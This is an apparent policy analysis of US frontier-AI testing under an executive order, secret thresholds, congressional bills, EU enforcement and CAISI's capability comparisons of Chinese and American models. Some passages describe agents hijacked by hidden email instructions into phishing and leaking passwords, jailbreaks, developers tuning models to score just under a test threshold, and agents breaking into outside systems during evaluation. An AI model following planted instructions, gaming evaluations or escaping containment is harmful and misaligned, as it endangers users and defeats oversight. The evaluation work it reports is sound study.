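Raising the share of dangerous models caught from 90 to 95 percent adds about 14 false alarms for each extra dangerous model caught. That is worthwhile if missing a dangerous model causes more than 14 times as much harm as flagging a harmless one. Raising the share from 95 to 99 percent adds about 51 false alarms for each extra dangerous model caught.

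Nobody can measure exactly how much harm these errors would do, but a missed danger would do more if the developer releases the weights, and less if hospitals can quickly fix the weaknesses that the model exploits. A false alarm deprives people of a useful product, including the hospitals that would have used it to find those weaknesses.

How much harm a false alarm does also depends on what the flag triggers. If it leads only to a closer look, the threshold can be low. Suppose the government uses the 99 percent row as a first round, which flags about 19 models, and then gives those models a slower test that is right 90 percent of the time. The second test would flag about 3.6 dangerous models and 1.5 harmless ones. That is about as many dangerous models as the single test caught, with fewer than half the false alarms. This only works if the two tests make different mistakes. If both rely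 on the same poor harness, a model that looks harmless in the first will probably look harmless in the second.

A real government wouldn't know that its test was 90 percent accurate, because measuring that would require a set of models already known to be dangerous or harmless. The best available substitute is to have experts fully examine some of the models that passed the quick test and count how many turn out to be dangerous.

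### What Executive Order 14409 sets up

The United States has a threshold of this kind for hacking. Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gives several agencies 60 days to set up two things, according to the Federal Register.

The first is a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and setting the level at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The director of the NSA decides after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser and the head of CISA. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

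The second is a voluntary framework that lets a developer ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The public may get the model later than these partners do. The order sets no minimum period for government access, so a developer could offer only three days.

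The order doesn't specify what should happen after an alarming result. No clause requires the developer to delay the launch or strengthen the safeguards. The threshold determines which models the government gets to look at first, and the main benefit is time for defenders to prepare.

Section 3 ends with a statement that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. The statement limits only what officials can do under that section, and another clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, so it is not a promise that the government won't block a release.

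In July, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identified three ways the scheme could miss a dangerous model: a major developer might decline to take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, or the review might be too short. It also warned that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems would give attackers a new target.

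### What is known of the framework

A White House official said the agencies finished the framework by its deadline, Stanciuc reported on 4 August. That day, White House staff went through it with selected companies. The administration hasn't published it, so almost everything known about it comes from unnamed people who were briefed.

According to Axios' *Scoop* (4 August 2026), the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define those capabilities or risks. Officials from several agencies would take part in the review, during which the models would stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them. The White House reportedly encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the ones they planned to release, which makes the results more relevant but leaves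 less time to fix problems the testers find.

The reported definition is broader than the order's because "national security risks" could include biological weapons, while the order mentions only cyber capabilities. It is also narrower, because the framework leaves out open models and reportedly states that nothing in it restricts them after release. This is a serious gap. An American company could publish the weights of a model as capable as the ones under review without the framework applying, and early warning is most valuable before an irreversible step like that.

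Even the companies involved may not know exactly what they are volunteering for. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September reports that they commented on a draft, but that the White House didn't let them scan or photograph the final version, so they are largely relying on memory. Sources said it was still unclear how to approach the government, who would review the models and which models were covered. One source summed up the definition of a covered model as "you know what I mean". The final version had no process for reporting incidents publicly. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators.

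The framework was still unpublished on 13 October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that day that outsiders didn't know, among other things, who had access to the framework or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

### Whether the threshold should be secret

A secret threshold makes it hard for developers to plan. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that they may not know in advance whether a model meets the threshold. They can ask the government, but only by telling it about an unfinished product. The firm also notes that the public cannot comment on the criteria, as it usually can on a federal standard, and that foreign developers may be reluctant to hand their models to an American intelligence agency.

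Outsiders also can't tell how often the test is wrong. In the example of 40 models, half the alarms were false even though the test was quite good, and nobody could have learned this from a secret list of flagged models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges models against it, with no outside expert to catch errors.

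Secrecy can also hide favouritism. Smaller AI companies weren't at the August meeting, and critics quoted by Nolan (2026) warn that Washington may be quietly deciding who gets a head start. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-source developers were mostly left out of the preview and that a coalition from the left and right wants the framework published.

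There are strong security reasons to keep the test itself secret. A realistic hacking test might include weaknesses in real networks or techniques the NSA has learned by watching foreign hackers. Once the tasks are public, they can end up in a model's training data. A developer who knew the exact threshold could also train a model to score just below it, and a foreign intelligence service could infer which attacks the United States feels least able to stop.

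These reasons don't extend to the rest of the framework. The order classifies only the benchmarking process. An attacker probably wouldn't benefit from knowing which office receives a model, how long the review takes, how a developer can dispute a result or what makes a company a trusted partner. Publishing these details would let smaller developers prepare and make favouritism harder.

The Federation of American Scientists suggests checking the secret part too, by having federally funded research centres with security clearances, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the tests. The agencies would keep the final decision, and NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners. The proposal acknowledges that this would take extra time and money, though the centres already have secure facilities and government contracts. The public would still have to trust the centres, but someone other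 than the NSA would have reviewed the tests.

### Releases the White House held back

The administration has twice kept a new American model from the public or had one withdrawn, both times in June 2026, before the framework existed.

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department placed Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models under export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic disputed the decision but had to take the models offline.

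Two weeks later, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. The first group had 20 partners, and chief executive Sam Altman told staff that the government was approving access customer by customer, according to Quartz (2026).

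OpenAI confirmed that it was limiting the release at the government's request. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* quotes the company as saying that this shouldn't become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users and cyber defenders. On 8 July, twelve days after the limited launch, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to a licence. The government decided who could use GPT-5.6 and when the public would get it. OpenAI formally agreed, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The think tank often criticises Trump, and Adam Conner, who wrote the article, also wrote the list of open questions about the framework. But he accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.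 He objects that the president used this power without explicit authority from Congress, published rules or a clear route to a court. In his hypothetical example, officials secretly make one party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and exclude the other's.

There is good evidence that the White House delayed releases, since OpenAI confirmed its own case. Whether this amounts to a lasting licensing system is less certain, because two cases in one month may show a government improvising after Mythos surprised it. In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until American systems were secure, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). But the Straits Times, citing the Telegraph, reported in October that Washington had withdrawn the request. On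 29 September, the White House also signed a one-page accord with six companies that relies on voluntary audits and outside evaluations. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a move in the opposite direction from the June order.

Companies still have to plan for a possible repeat of June's delay. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) argues that holding back American models threatens to slow innovation and help Chinese rivals win customers abroad. A twelve-day delay is unlikely to do that, but a delay of unknown length, for reasons the company can't see or challenge, could do more damage.

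### What Congress has proposed

Several bills would replace this arrangement with a law. The table compares them with the American order and the EU's AI Act.

| Instrument | Trigger | Tester | Time limit | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 (in force, voluntary) | Cyber capabilities above a classified threshold | NSA and other agencies | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Early access for the government and chosen partners |
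| American AI Security Act (bill) | First release of a covered model, or deployment after a substantial change | NSA | 30 days, plus up to 30 more | Developer must generally follow the NSA's recommendations, but can deploy if the government misses its deadline |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Being a very large frontier developer | Licensed independent organisations | Ongoing assessments | Commerce can suspend or restrict a model if it finds an imminent catastrophic risk |
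| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (2025 bill) | Deployment of an advanced AI system | Department of Energy programme | No deployment until the developer complies | Fines of at least $1 million a day |
| Bill close to Anthropic's proposals (reported October 2026) | Foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage or over 50 deaths or injuries | Independent evaluators | Evaluators report an immediate danger within 72 hours | Commerce can ask a judge to stop the model |
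| EU AI Act (in force) | Doubts about compliance, or a systemic risk | European Commission or experts it appoints | No approval needed before release | Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |

The American AI Security Act comes closest to turning the order into a requirement. It would require developers to give the NSA their models and information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The bill was introduced in November and went to the House committees on Energy and Commerce and on Intelligence, MeriTalk reported.

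The bill's deadline protects developers from indefinite delay. If 40 models a year each need a 30-day review, the NSA will have about three under review at any time, or between six and seven if it always uses the extension. Reviews of substantial modifications would add to that. If the NSA fell behind, it would let models through by default before finishing the tests, possibly including the most dangerous ones if those take longest to examine. If models had to wait for approval instead, the same staff shortage would keep harmless ones off the market. Congress could reduce both problems by funding enough testers, or by letting the NSA ask a court for more time when early results are alarming.

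Even 60 days is too short for a laboratory trial with novices, so the NSA would have to rely on automated tests and experts.

Representatives Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act puts the duty on the company instead. Under the text dated 22 July (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), licensed verifiers would assess a very large developer's safety framework, governance and risk monitoring. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* describes it as a separate bill based on one part of the pair's earlier draft, the Great American AI Act. By mid-November, the bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties.

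The Secretary of Commerce's emergency power in the FRONTIER Act would cover development and internal use as well as deployment, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). This is an advantage over a review just before release, because in the incidents of 2026 agents broke into outside systems during training or evaluation, when no release was due. Periodic assessments of a company could reveal poor containment before a model exists, though they may provide less information about what a particular model can do.

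The bill close to Anthropic's proposals would give the government less freedom. No agency could suspend a model without a judge's approval, according to a Reuters report relayed in Mehr News' *تلاش آنتروپیک برای دخالت در قانونگذاری هوش مصنوعی*. The danger would have to come from biological weapons, a cyberattack or a model getting around its developer's controls. Requiring a judge's approval protects companies from political pressure, and a judge can act within hours in an emergency. But it may be hard to prove from a test result alone that harm is imminent, because a test measures what a model could do, not whether someone is about to use it that way.

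The 2025 U.S. Senate bill is much harsher and would ban deployment by anyone who doesn't comply. Among other proposals in Congress, Senator Mark Warner's SAFE AI Act would have NIST lead the testing. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to shut their systems down, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents.

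None of these bills has become law, and any that don't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. Crowell & Moring expects the new Democratic majorities to push for rules on frontier models, but considers their scope and timing uncertain because the president is a Republican.

### The European Commission's powers

The EU already has a binding system, although it applies mostly after models are released. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model to check compliance when the developer's documents are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a risk from the most capable models that could affect the EU as a whole. It can appoint independent experts and request access to the model through a programming interface or to its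 source code.

If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can request under Article 93 that the developer reduce the risk. It can also request that the developer restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A developer that refuses access or ignores such a request can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

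The Act doesn't require the Commission's approval before a launch, so a false alarm doesn't delay it. But a dangerous model may be available for weeks before the Commission acts. That may be acceptable for a closed model, whose developer can switch it off, but it works poorly for open-weight models, because the developer can't withdraw copies that people have already downloaded.

### Voluntary or mandatory testing

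The best argument for voluntary testing is that nobody yet knows where the thresholds should be. If a statute had fixed a test in 2023, that test would now measure skills that every leading model has. Under a voluntary arrangement, testers can switch to a better test when they find one, and developers may share more with testers who can't punish them. A false alarm also does less damage, since the developer can look at the evidence and disagree. However, this argument supports letting an agency update the test, which a mandatory law could also allow.

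A stronger practical argument for voluntary testing is that American and British institutes examined unreleased models for years without a law requiring companies to allow it. Supporters can reasonably ask what a legal duty would add, besides legal costs, when the leading companies already cooperate.

It would add the companies that don't cooperate. In the example of 40 models, suppose the developer of one of the four dangerous models stays away. The average number of missed dangerous models rises from 0.4 to 1.3, because one of them is never tested. Even a perfect test of the other 39 would miss that one. A developer has most reason to stay away when it suspects a bad result, or when it is losing a race and can't spare a month. Gottheimer also argues that private testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews.

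Some developers now want the law to require testing. In an essay published on 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called for rigorous, mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Anthropic stands to gain because it already pays for extensive testing, and a legal requirement would impose the same cost on competitors that don't. This is a reason to exempt small developers whose models are far from the frontier, though it doesn't make Amodei's argument wrong.

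Mandatory testing has its own risks. The more that depends on a test result, the more an administration can gain by manipulating it. If companies need a licence to release a model, an administration could withhold one to punish a company for its politics. American courts may also treat some of what a model produces as protected speech, in which case a licensing law would probably need clear standards, quick decisions and access to a judge.

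The events of June weaken the usual case for keeping testing voluntary, because they show that companies can face compulsion even without a testing law. Ropes & Gray had warned that voluntary schemes tend to become expected, and that a company that stays out may face informal pressure. Anthropic and OpenAI had to respond to government demands under rules they couldn't read. A statute with a deadline and a right of appeal would have protected them more than the voluntary order did.

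Congress could also require testing but leave the power to block a release to the courts. Every developer above a published size would have to submit its most capable models, including those it plans to release as open weights, and the testers would report to officials and to the developer. The developer could then release the model unless the government persuaded a judge to stop it. A worrying test result would lead only to a dispute over the evidence, and a test with many false alarms can't justify much more than that.

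## Placing American and Chinese models on one scale

When a government holds back a model so that defenders can prepare, the time it gains depends partly on how soon a developer in another country offers the same abilities. The *capability lag* is how long one country's models take to match a level of capability that another's have already reached. In 2026 NIST's testing centre, then called CAISI, estimated how far Chinese models lagged behind American ones and published enough of its method for outsiders to check parts of the result.

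The centre got this task when it became CAISI. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) put it in charge of assessing American and "adversary" AI systems, the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition. It also gave the centre the job of looking for backdoors and other hidden malicious behaviour in adversaries' models. Seven weeks later, the U.S. government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) added research on whether Chinese frontier models repeat Communist Party talking points and censor their answers. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the plan also called for CAISI and the national security agencies to look for weaknesses in foreign AI used in critical infrastructure.

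The Commerce statement also gave the centre the job of representing American interests abroad and helping "ensure U.S. dominance of international AI standards". A body that both tests models and promotes American interests has a motive to find American models ahead, so it's worth checking how much its results depend on its own choices.

### The first DeepSeek evaluation

CAISI published its first comparison on 30 September 2025. It tested three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) against OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* explains that CAISI ran DeepSeek's models from downloaded weights instead of using the company's online service. The results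 therefore apply to the models without any filters DeepSeek adds for its customers.

The best American model beat V3.1, the best of the three DeepSeek models, on almost every test. The gap varied a lot, as these scores from a later report by CAISI (2025) show. Gpt-oss is an open-weight model, like the DeepSeek models.

| Test | GPT-5 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking exercises) | 73.5% | 49.5% | 40.0% |
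| CVE-Bench (exploiting known software flaws) | 65.6% | 42.2% | 36.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | 63.0% | 42.6% | 54.8% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 86.9% | 71.2% | 79.3% |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 89.8% | 85.5% | 89.0% |

A comparison based only on MMLU-Pro would have shown the two countries level, while one based only on Cybench would have shown a huge American lead.

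The security results were worse for DeepSeek. CAISI tested *agent hijacking*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents built on American frontier models. In a simulation, hijacked DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails and handed over passwords. CAISI also tried a common *jailbreak*, a way of wording a request so that the model ignores its safeguards. When the jailbreak was used, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

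Hijacking and jailbreaks affect different people. A company that builds an email assistant on an easily hijacked model puts its own customers at risk. Weak resistance to jailbreaks matters less in an open-weight model, because a criminal who downloads it can train the refusals away.

To measure censorship, CAISI asked politically sensitive questions and counted how many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives the answers contained. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many as the American ones. The language of the question can make a large difference. CAISI used a larger set of questions to test Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi's answers agreed with about 26 percent of the party's talking points in Chinese but only 7 percent in English, so testing only in English would have missed most of the censorship.

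Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said "American AI dominates" when he announced the DeepSeek results, and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". Eric Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, called the evaluation a political hit piece. Hartford makes uncensored versions of open models, so he has a stake in their reputation. He pointed out that the report contains no evidence of backdoors or stolen data, and that a model running on the user's own computer sends nothing to China. He also objected that CAISI used private benchmarks nobody else could run and didn't test American models for American bias.

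Hartford is right that being easy to jailbreak is different from being malicious, and that Lutnick's language went well beyond the measurements. But he is wrong that CAISI compared DeepSeek with no other open models, since the comparison included gpt-oss. A stronger objection is that one American open model isn't enough to show whether the security problems come from DeepSeek or from open models in general.

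CAISI has since published results that favour Chinese developers. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reported that none of the publicly known hijacking attacks worked on that Chinese model. In 2025 CAISI found GPT-5-mini 35 percent cheaper on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance, but in 2026 it found the next DeepSeek model cheaper than its closest American equivalent on most tests. An agency that only wanted to discredit Chinese AI would have had little reason to publish these results.

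### The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

DeepSeek released V4 Pro in late April 2026, and CAISI (2026) published its evaluation on 1 May. CAISI concluded that V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model it had tested and trailed the American frontier by about eight months. The scores below are for each model set to reason for as long as it can.

| Domain | Test | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 |
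|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% (estimated) |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| Software | PortBench | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 79% | 63% | No result | 46% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
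| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |
| All | Score on CAISI's scale | 1260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 749 ± 46 | 800 ± 28 |

CTF-Archive-Diamond consists of 285 difficult capture-the-flag exercises that CAISI took from a training platform at Arizona State University. In PortBench, which CAISI also built, a model gets a working command-line program and must rewrite it in another programming language. The model's score is the share of hidden checks that the new version passes.

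PortBench and the set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles that CAISI used are *held-out tests*, which testers keep private. This guards against *contamination*, where test material appears in a model's training data and can inflate its score. The ARC-AGI-2 set is only "semi-private" because a few outside parties may have seen the puzzles.

In the software and hacking tests, the models worked as agents in Inspect's ReAct harness, a simple loop in which the model reasons, runs a command and reads the result. CAISI gave every model the same budget of 1 million weighted tokens per task for PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond, and 500,000 for SWE-Bench Verified. Tokens are weighted because an agent rereads its earlier work at every step, and rereading costs much less than writing. Output tokens count in full, new input tokens count at 23 percent, and all input tokens, including reread ones, count at another 2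 percent. An agent that writes 200,000 tokens, reads 1 million new tokens and takes in 20 million input tokens altogether therefore uses 200,000 + 230,000 + 400,000 = 830,000 weighted tokens.

CAISI ran V4 on rented servers with the settings DeepSeek recommends. A mistake in this setup could make the model look weaker than it is, so CAISI repeated a test for which DeepSeek had already reported a score. Handy AI's *Model Drop* reports that V4 scored 90 percent on GPQA-Diamond in CAISI's test and 90.1 percent in DeepSeek's.

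This check is good evidence that V4 was running properly, but GPQA-Diamond is a multiple-choice test that doesn't need an agent harness. On SWE-Bench Verified, which does need one, DeepSeek reported 80.6 percent and CAISI measured 74 percent. CAISI says its scores on that test tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, harness and token budget. So CAISI's harness could still have lowered V4's scores on agent tasks, including the two on which V4 did worst.

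DeepSeek's published scores made V4 look about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which CAISI described as two months old. But DeepSeek wrote in its technical report, in a passage quoted by Willison, that V4 falls slightly short of GPT-5.4 and trails the best models by "approximately 3 to 6 months", compared with CAISI's estimate of eight months.

### How nine tests become one score

CAISI combines the test results using *item response theory*, a method examiners developed to compare students. If two students take different exams, their marks alone don't show who is better, because one exam may have been harder. The method estimates the difficulty of every question and the ability of every student at the same time.

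CAISI treats the AI models as students and the tasks as questions. It uses the simplest version, the one-parameter model, which rests on the same formula that NIST's statisticians used to estimate the uncertainty of benchmark scores. Rearranged to give the chance *p* that a model of ability *a* solves a task of difficulty *d*, the formula is:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a - d)}}$$

If ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50 percent. It approaches 100 percent as ability rises above difficulty and zero as it falls below.

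A computer estimates the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties together by finding the values that best fit all the recorded successes and failures. A task that only the strongest models solve gets a high difficulty, and a model that solves many such tasks gets a high ability. For the May report, CAISI fitted 35 models and 16 benchmarks together. CAISI does not have to run every model on every benchmark, as long as the benchmarks have enough models in common to link them.

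CAISI then stretches the abilities onto a scale like the Elo ratings that chess players use. On this scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving any given task by ten:

$$\frac{\text{odds for model A}}{\text{odds for model B}} = 10^{(A - B)/400}$$

A lead of 200 points multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by the square root of ten, or about 3.2, which CAISI rounds to three. Only differences between scores matter, because adding 500 points to every model and every task would change none of the predictions. V4's score of 800 is therefore informative only when compared with other scores.

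Opus 4.6 leads V4 by 199 points, which multiplies the odds by about 3.1. On a task that V4 solves half the time, V4's odds are 1 to 1 and those of Opus 4.6 are about 3.1 to 1, so Opus 4.6 should succeed about 76 percent of the time. GPT-5.5 leads V4 by 460 points. Its odds are about 14 to 1, a success rate of 93 percent. On harder and easier tasks, the same leads give different percentages:

| Task | DeepSeek V4 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
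|---|---|---|---|
| Hard for V4 | 10% | 26% | 61% |
| Medium | 50% | 76% | 93% |
| Easy for V4 | 90% | 97% | 99% |

For a government worried about hacking, the first row probably matters most. Two models with nearly equal scores on easy tasks can still differ on a hard attack, with one usually completing it and the other usually failing.

The formula assumes that a model with more ability has a better chance on every task. That isn't quite true here, since V4 scored higher than Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests. These tests have only 30 to 58 problems each, so the differences could be partly luck. But if Chinese developers really were ahead in mathematics and behind in hacking, a single score that averaged the two wouldn't accurately describe either.

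### From points to months

CAISI expresses the gap in months by finding when American models had the same score. One way is to identify the American model with the closest performance. CAISI found that V4 performs about as well as GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, about eight months before V4.

The other way is to draw a line through the scores of each country's best models over time and measure the horizontal distance between the lines. According to CAISI's July report on GLM-5.2, the lines include only models that scored higher than every earlier model from the same country. They start with the release of OpenAI's o1, when the best models began to reason before answering. The chart in the May report uses only publicly released models.

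Differences in score can be roughly converted into months of progress. If GPT-5 scores about 800, as CAISI's comparison implies, the best American models gained 460 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out in the same month as V4. That is about 55 points a month, so V4's 28-point margin of error equals only about half a month of progress.

The choice between the two methods can matter more than this margin. Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, but a straight line from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 reaches that model's score of 999 in late November 2025. A Chinese model that matched Opus 4.6 in late April would have been two to three months behind by release date and five months behind by the trend line. CAISI's own line uses more models and may have a different slope, but any named model can lie above or below the trend. Anyone giving an estimate in months should therefore state which method they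 used.

A lag in months also depends on how fast the leading country improves. If American progress had been half as fast, the same 460-point gap between V4 and GPT-5.5 would have meant a lag about twice as long.

### How much depends on three tests

Florian Brand made the most specific criticism of the V4 evaluation in *Latest open artifacts (#21)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026), an issue of the newsletter on open models that he publishes with Nathan Lambert. He attributes the large gap to V4's bad scores on CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. The published scores support this. On the other six tests, all public, V4 beats Opus 4.6 on four and is one point behind on a fifth.

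Testing the criticism doesn't require refitting CAISI's model. In one-parameter item response theory, if several models attempt the same tasks, their order depends only on the weighted share of tasks each one solves. CAISI gives the five domains equal weight and divides each domain's weight equally among its tests. Applying these weights to the rounded scores gives the averages below. When a test is removed, its weight goes to the other tests in its domain, or to the other domains if it was the only one.

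| Tests counted | DeepSeek V4 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | 63.1% | 70.7% | 83.1% |
| Without ARC-AGI-2 | 67.3% | 72.7% | 84.1% |
| Without ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench | 71.1% | 75.0% | 84.5% |
| Without ARC-AGI-2, PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond | 84.1% | 84.7% | 88.9% |

Without those three tests, V4 and Opus 4.6 are practically tied, which is close to DeepSeek's own figures. The three tests make up half the total weight. ARC-AGI-2 and CTF-Archive-Diamond count for 20 percent each because each is the only test in its domain, while each mathematics test counts for less than 7 percent.

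But the six remaining tests barely separate the models, so they aren't a fairer basis for comparison. GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller and cheaper model, averages 81.7 percent on them, only three points below Opus 4.6. Every model scores at least 90 percent on the mathematics tests, so even a much better model could score only slightly higher. The three disputed tests determine the result largely because they are still hard enough for strong models to get different scores.

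CAISI answers the charge of selection by saying that it committed to its set of benchmarks in advance and didn't choose them by their results. This rules out the worst suspicion, that the centre tried many tests and kept those that made V4 look bad, but it doesn't show that the weights are right. Nobody can prove that abstract puzzles deserve three times the weight of a mathematics competition, and reasonable testers could have fixed a different set in advance and found a shorter lag. By July, CAISI had dropped ARC-AGI-2 from its overall score and added a hacking test, so its May and July figures come from slightly different scales.

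Brand also objects to each of the three tests. V4 attempted only some of the exercises in CTF-Archive-Diamond, and CAISI used the fitted model to estimate the rest of its score. The estimated part adds no new evidence about V4, so its hacking result is based on fewer tasks than the other models' results. This is a weakness in the domain that matters most for public safety, but it doesn't explain the whole gap. Even if V4 had equalled Opus 4.6 on this test, its average over all nine would have risen only to 65.9 percent, still almost five points behind.

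The objection to ARC-AGI-2 is weaker. CAISI averages the scores differently from the official leaderboard, so its figures aren't comparable with published ones, but it uses the same method for every model in its table.

PortBench is the hardest to judge because it is private. Outsiders can't check whether its tasks are clear, whether its hidden tests reject correct programs, or whether it happens to suit American models. Its scores are also less precise than its weight suggests. CAISI's later report gives V4's score as 43.8 percent with a standard error of 5.4, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 33 to 54 percent.

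Keeping PortBench private also protects it from contamination, and the scores suggest why CAISI wanted that protection. V4 trails Opus 4.6 by 5 percentage points on SWE-Bench Verified, which is public, and by 16 on PortBench. The gap may be wider on PortBench because that test is harder and so better at separating the two models. V4 could instead have seen some of the public tasks, but that explanation fits the other results less well. V4 also trails badly on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public, and it is level with GPT-5.4 mini on both software tests. If contamination had helped only V4, V4 should have scored higher than GPT-5.4 mini on SWE-Bench Verified.

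CAISI has promised a detailed description of PortBench. It could also let another institute run the test on the same models, which would check the results without making the tasks public. The UK institute would be a natural choice because it already evaluates Chinese models with CAISI.

### Whether the harness was fair

Brand also complains that the models can do more than they do in CAISI's simple harness. Developers train their models to work in particular coding tools, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, and Brand thinks a fair comparison would test each model in the tool it was trained to use, with prompts tailored to that model.

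With a common harness, any difference in scores comes from the models and not from the tools around them. But an attacker can choose the tools that work best with a model, so a safety agency also needs to know how the model performs with those tools. Small adjustments can also affect scores. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, it used a special prompt supplied by the developer, Z.ai. Scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it.

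It isn't clear whether a better harness would help American or Chinese models more. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 also worked without their preferred tools, and they might gain as much as V4 or more. Lambert, Brand's co-author, agrees that the benchmarks are imperfect but thinks closed models are further ahead than Brand does. CAISI could settle part of the question by running each model on PortBench twice, once in the common harness and once in the developer's, and publishing both scores.

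### Comparing costs

A cheap model can spread faster than a better one, so CAISI also compares what models cost to use. It first removed every American model that did significantly worse than V4 on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of the seven tests CAISI could compare, and its cost ranged from 53 percent less to 41 percent more.

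Prices per token don't show this directly, because the two companies charge differently for different kinds of token. For V4, DeepSeek charges $1.74 per million tokens of new input, $0.0145 for input that its servers have recently processed, and $3.48 for output. For GPT-5.4 mini, OpenAI charges $0.75, $0.075 and $4.50 for the same three kinds. An agent that reads 1 million new tokens, rereads 19 million and writes 200,000 costs about $2.71 with V4 and $3.08 with GPT-5.4 mini. If it rereads only 4 million, it costs about $2.49 with V4 and $1.95 with GPT-5.4 mini. So which model is cheaper depends on the kind of work, even when both use the same number of tokens.

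CAISI compares costs only on tasks that both models solved. This avoids rewarding a model for giving up quickly, but it leaves out the money a user spends on failed attempts. A model that costs $1 per attempt and succeeds half the time costs $2 per success on average. The comparison also uses only one American model. V4's lead over GPT-5.4 mini is 51 points, within the combined margin of error, so they are a reasonable pair, but a different rule for choosing the reference model could have produced a different result.

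List prices may not reflect what it costs to run a model either. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), Chris McGuire argues that Chinese government subsidies probably help keep DeepSeek's prices low. He also notes that DeepSeek lacked the chips to serve V4 Pro to most customers, so most couldn't get it at the list price. Because V4 is open-weight, other companies can host it and set their own prices, which would be a better guide to what users outside China pay.

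### Different lags for different abilities

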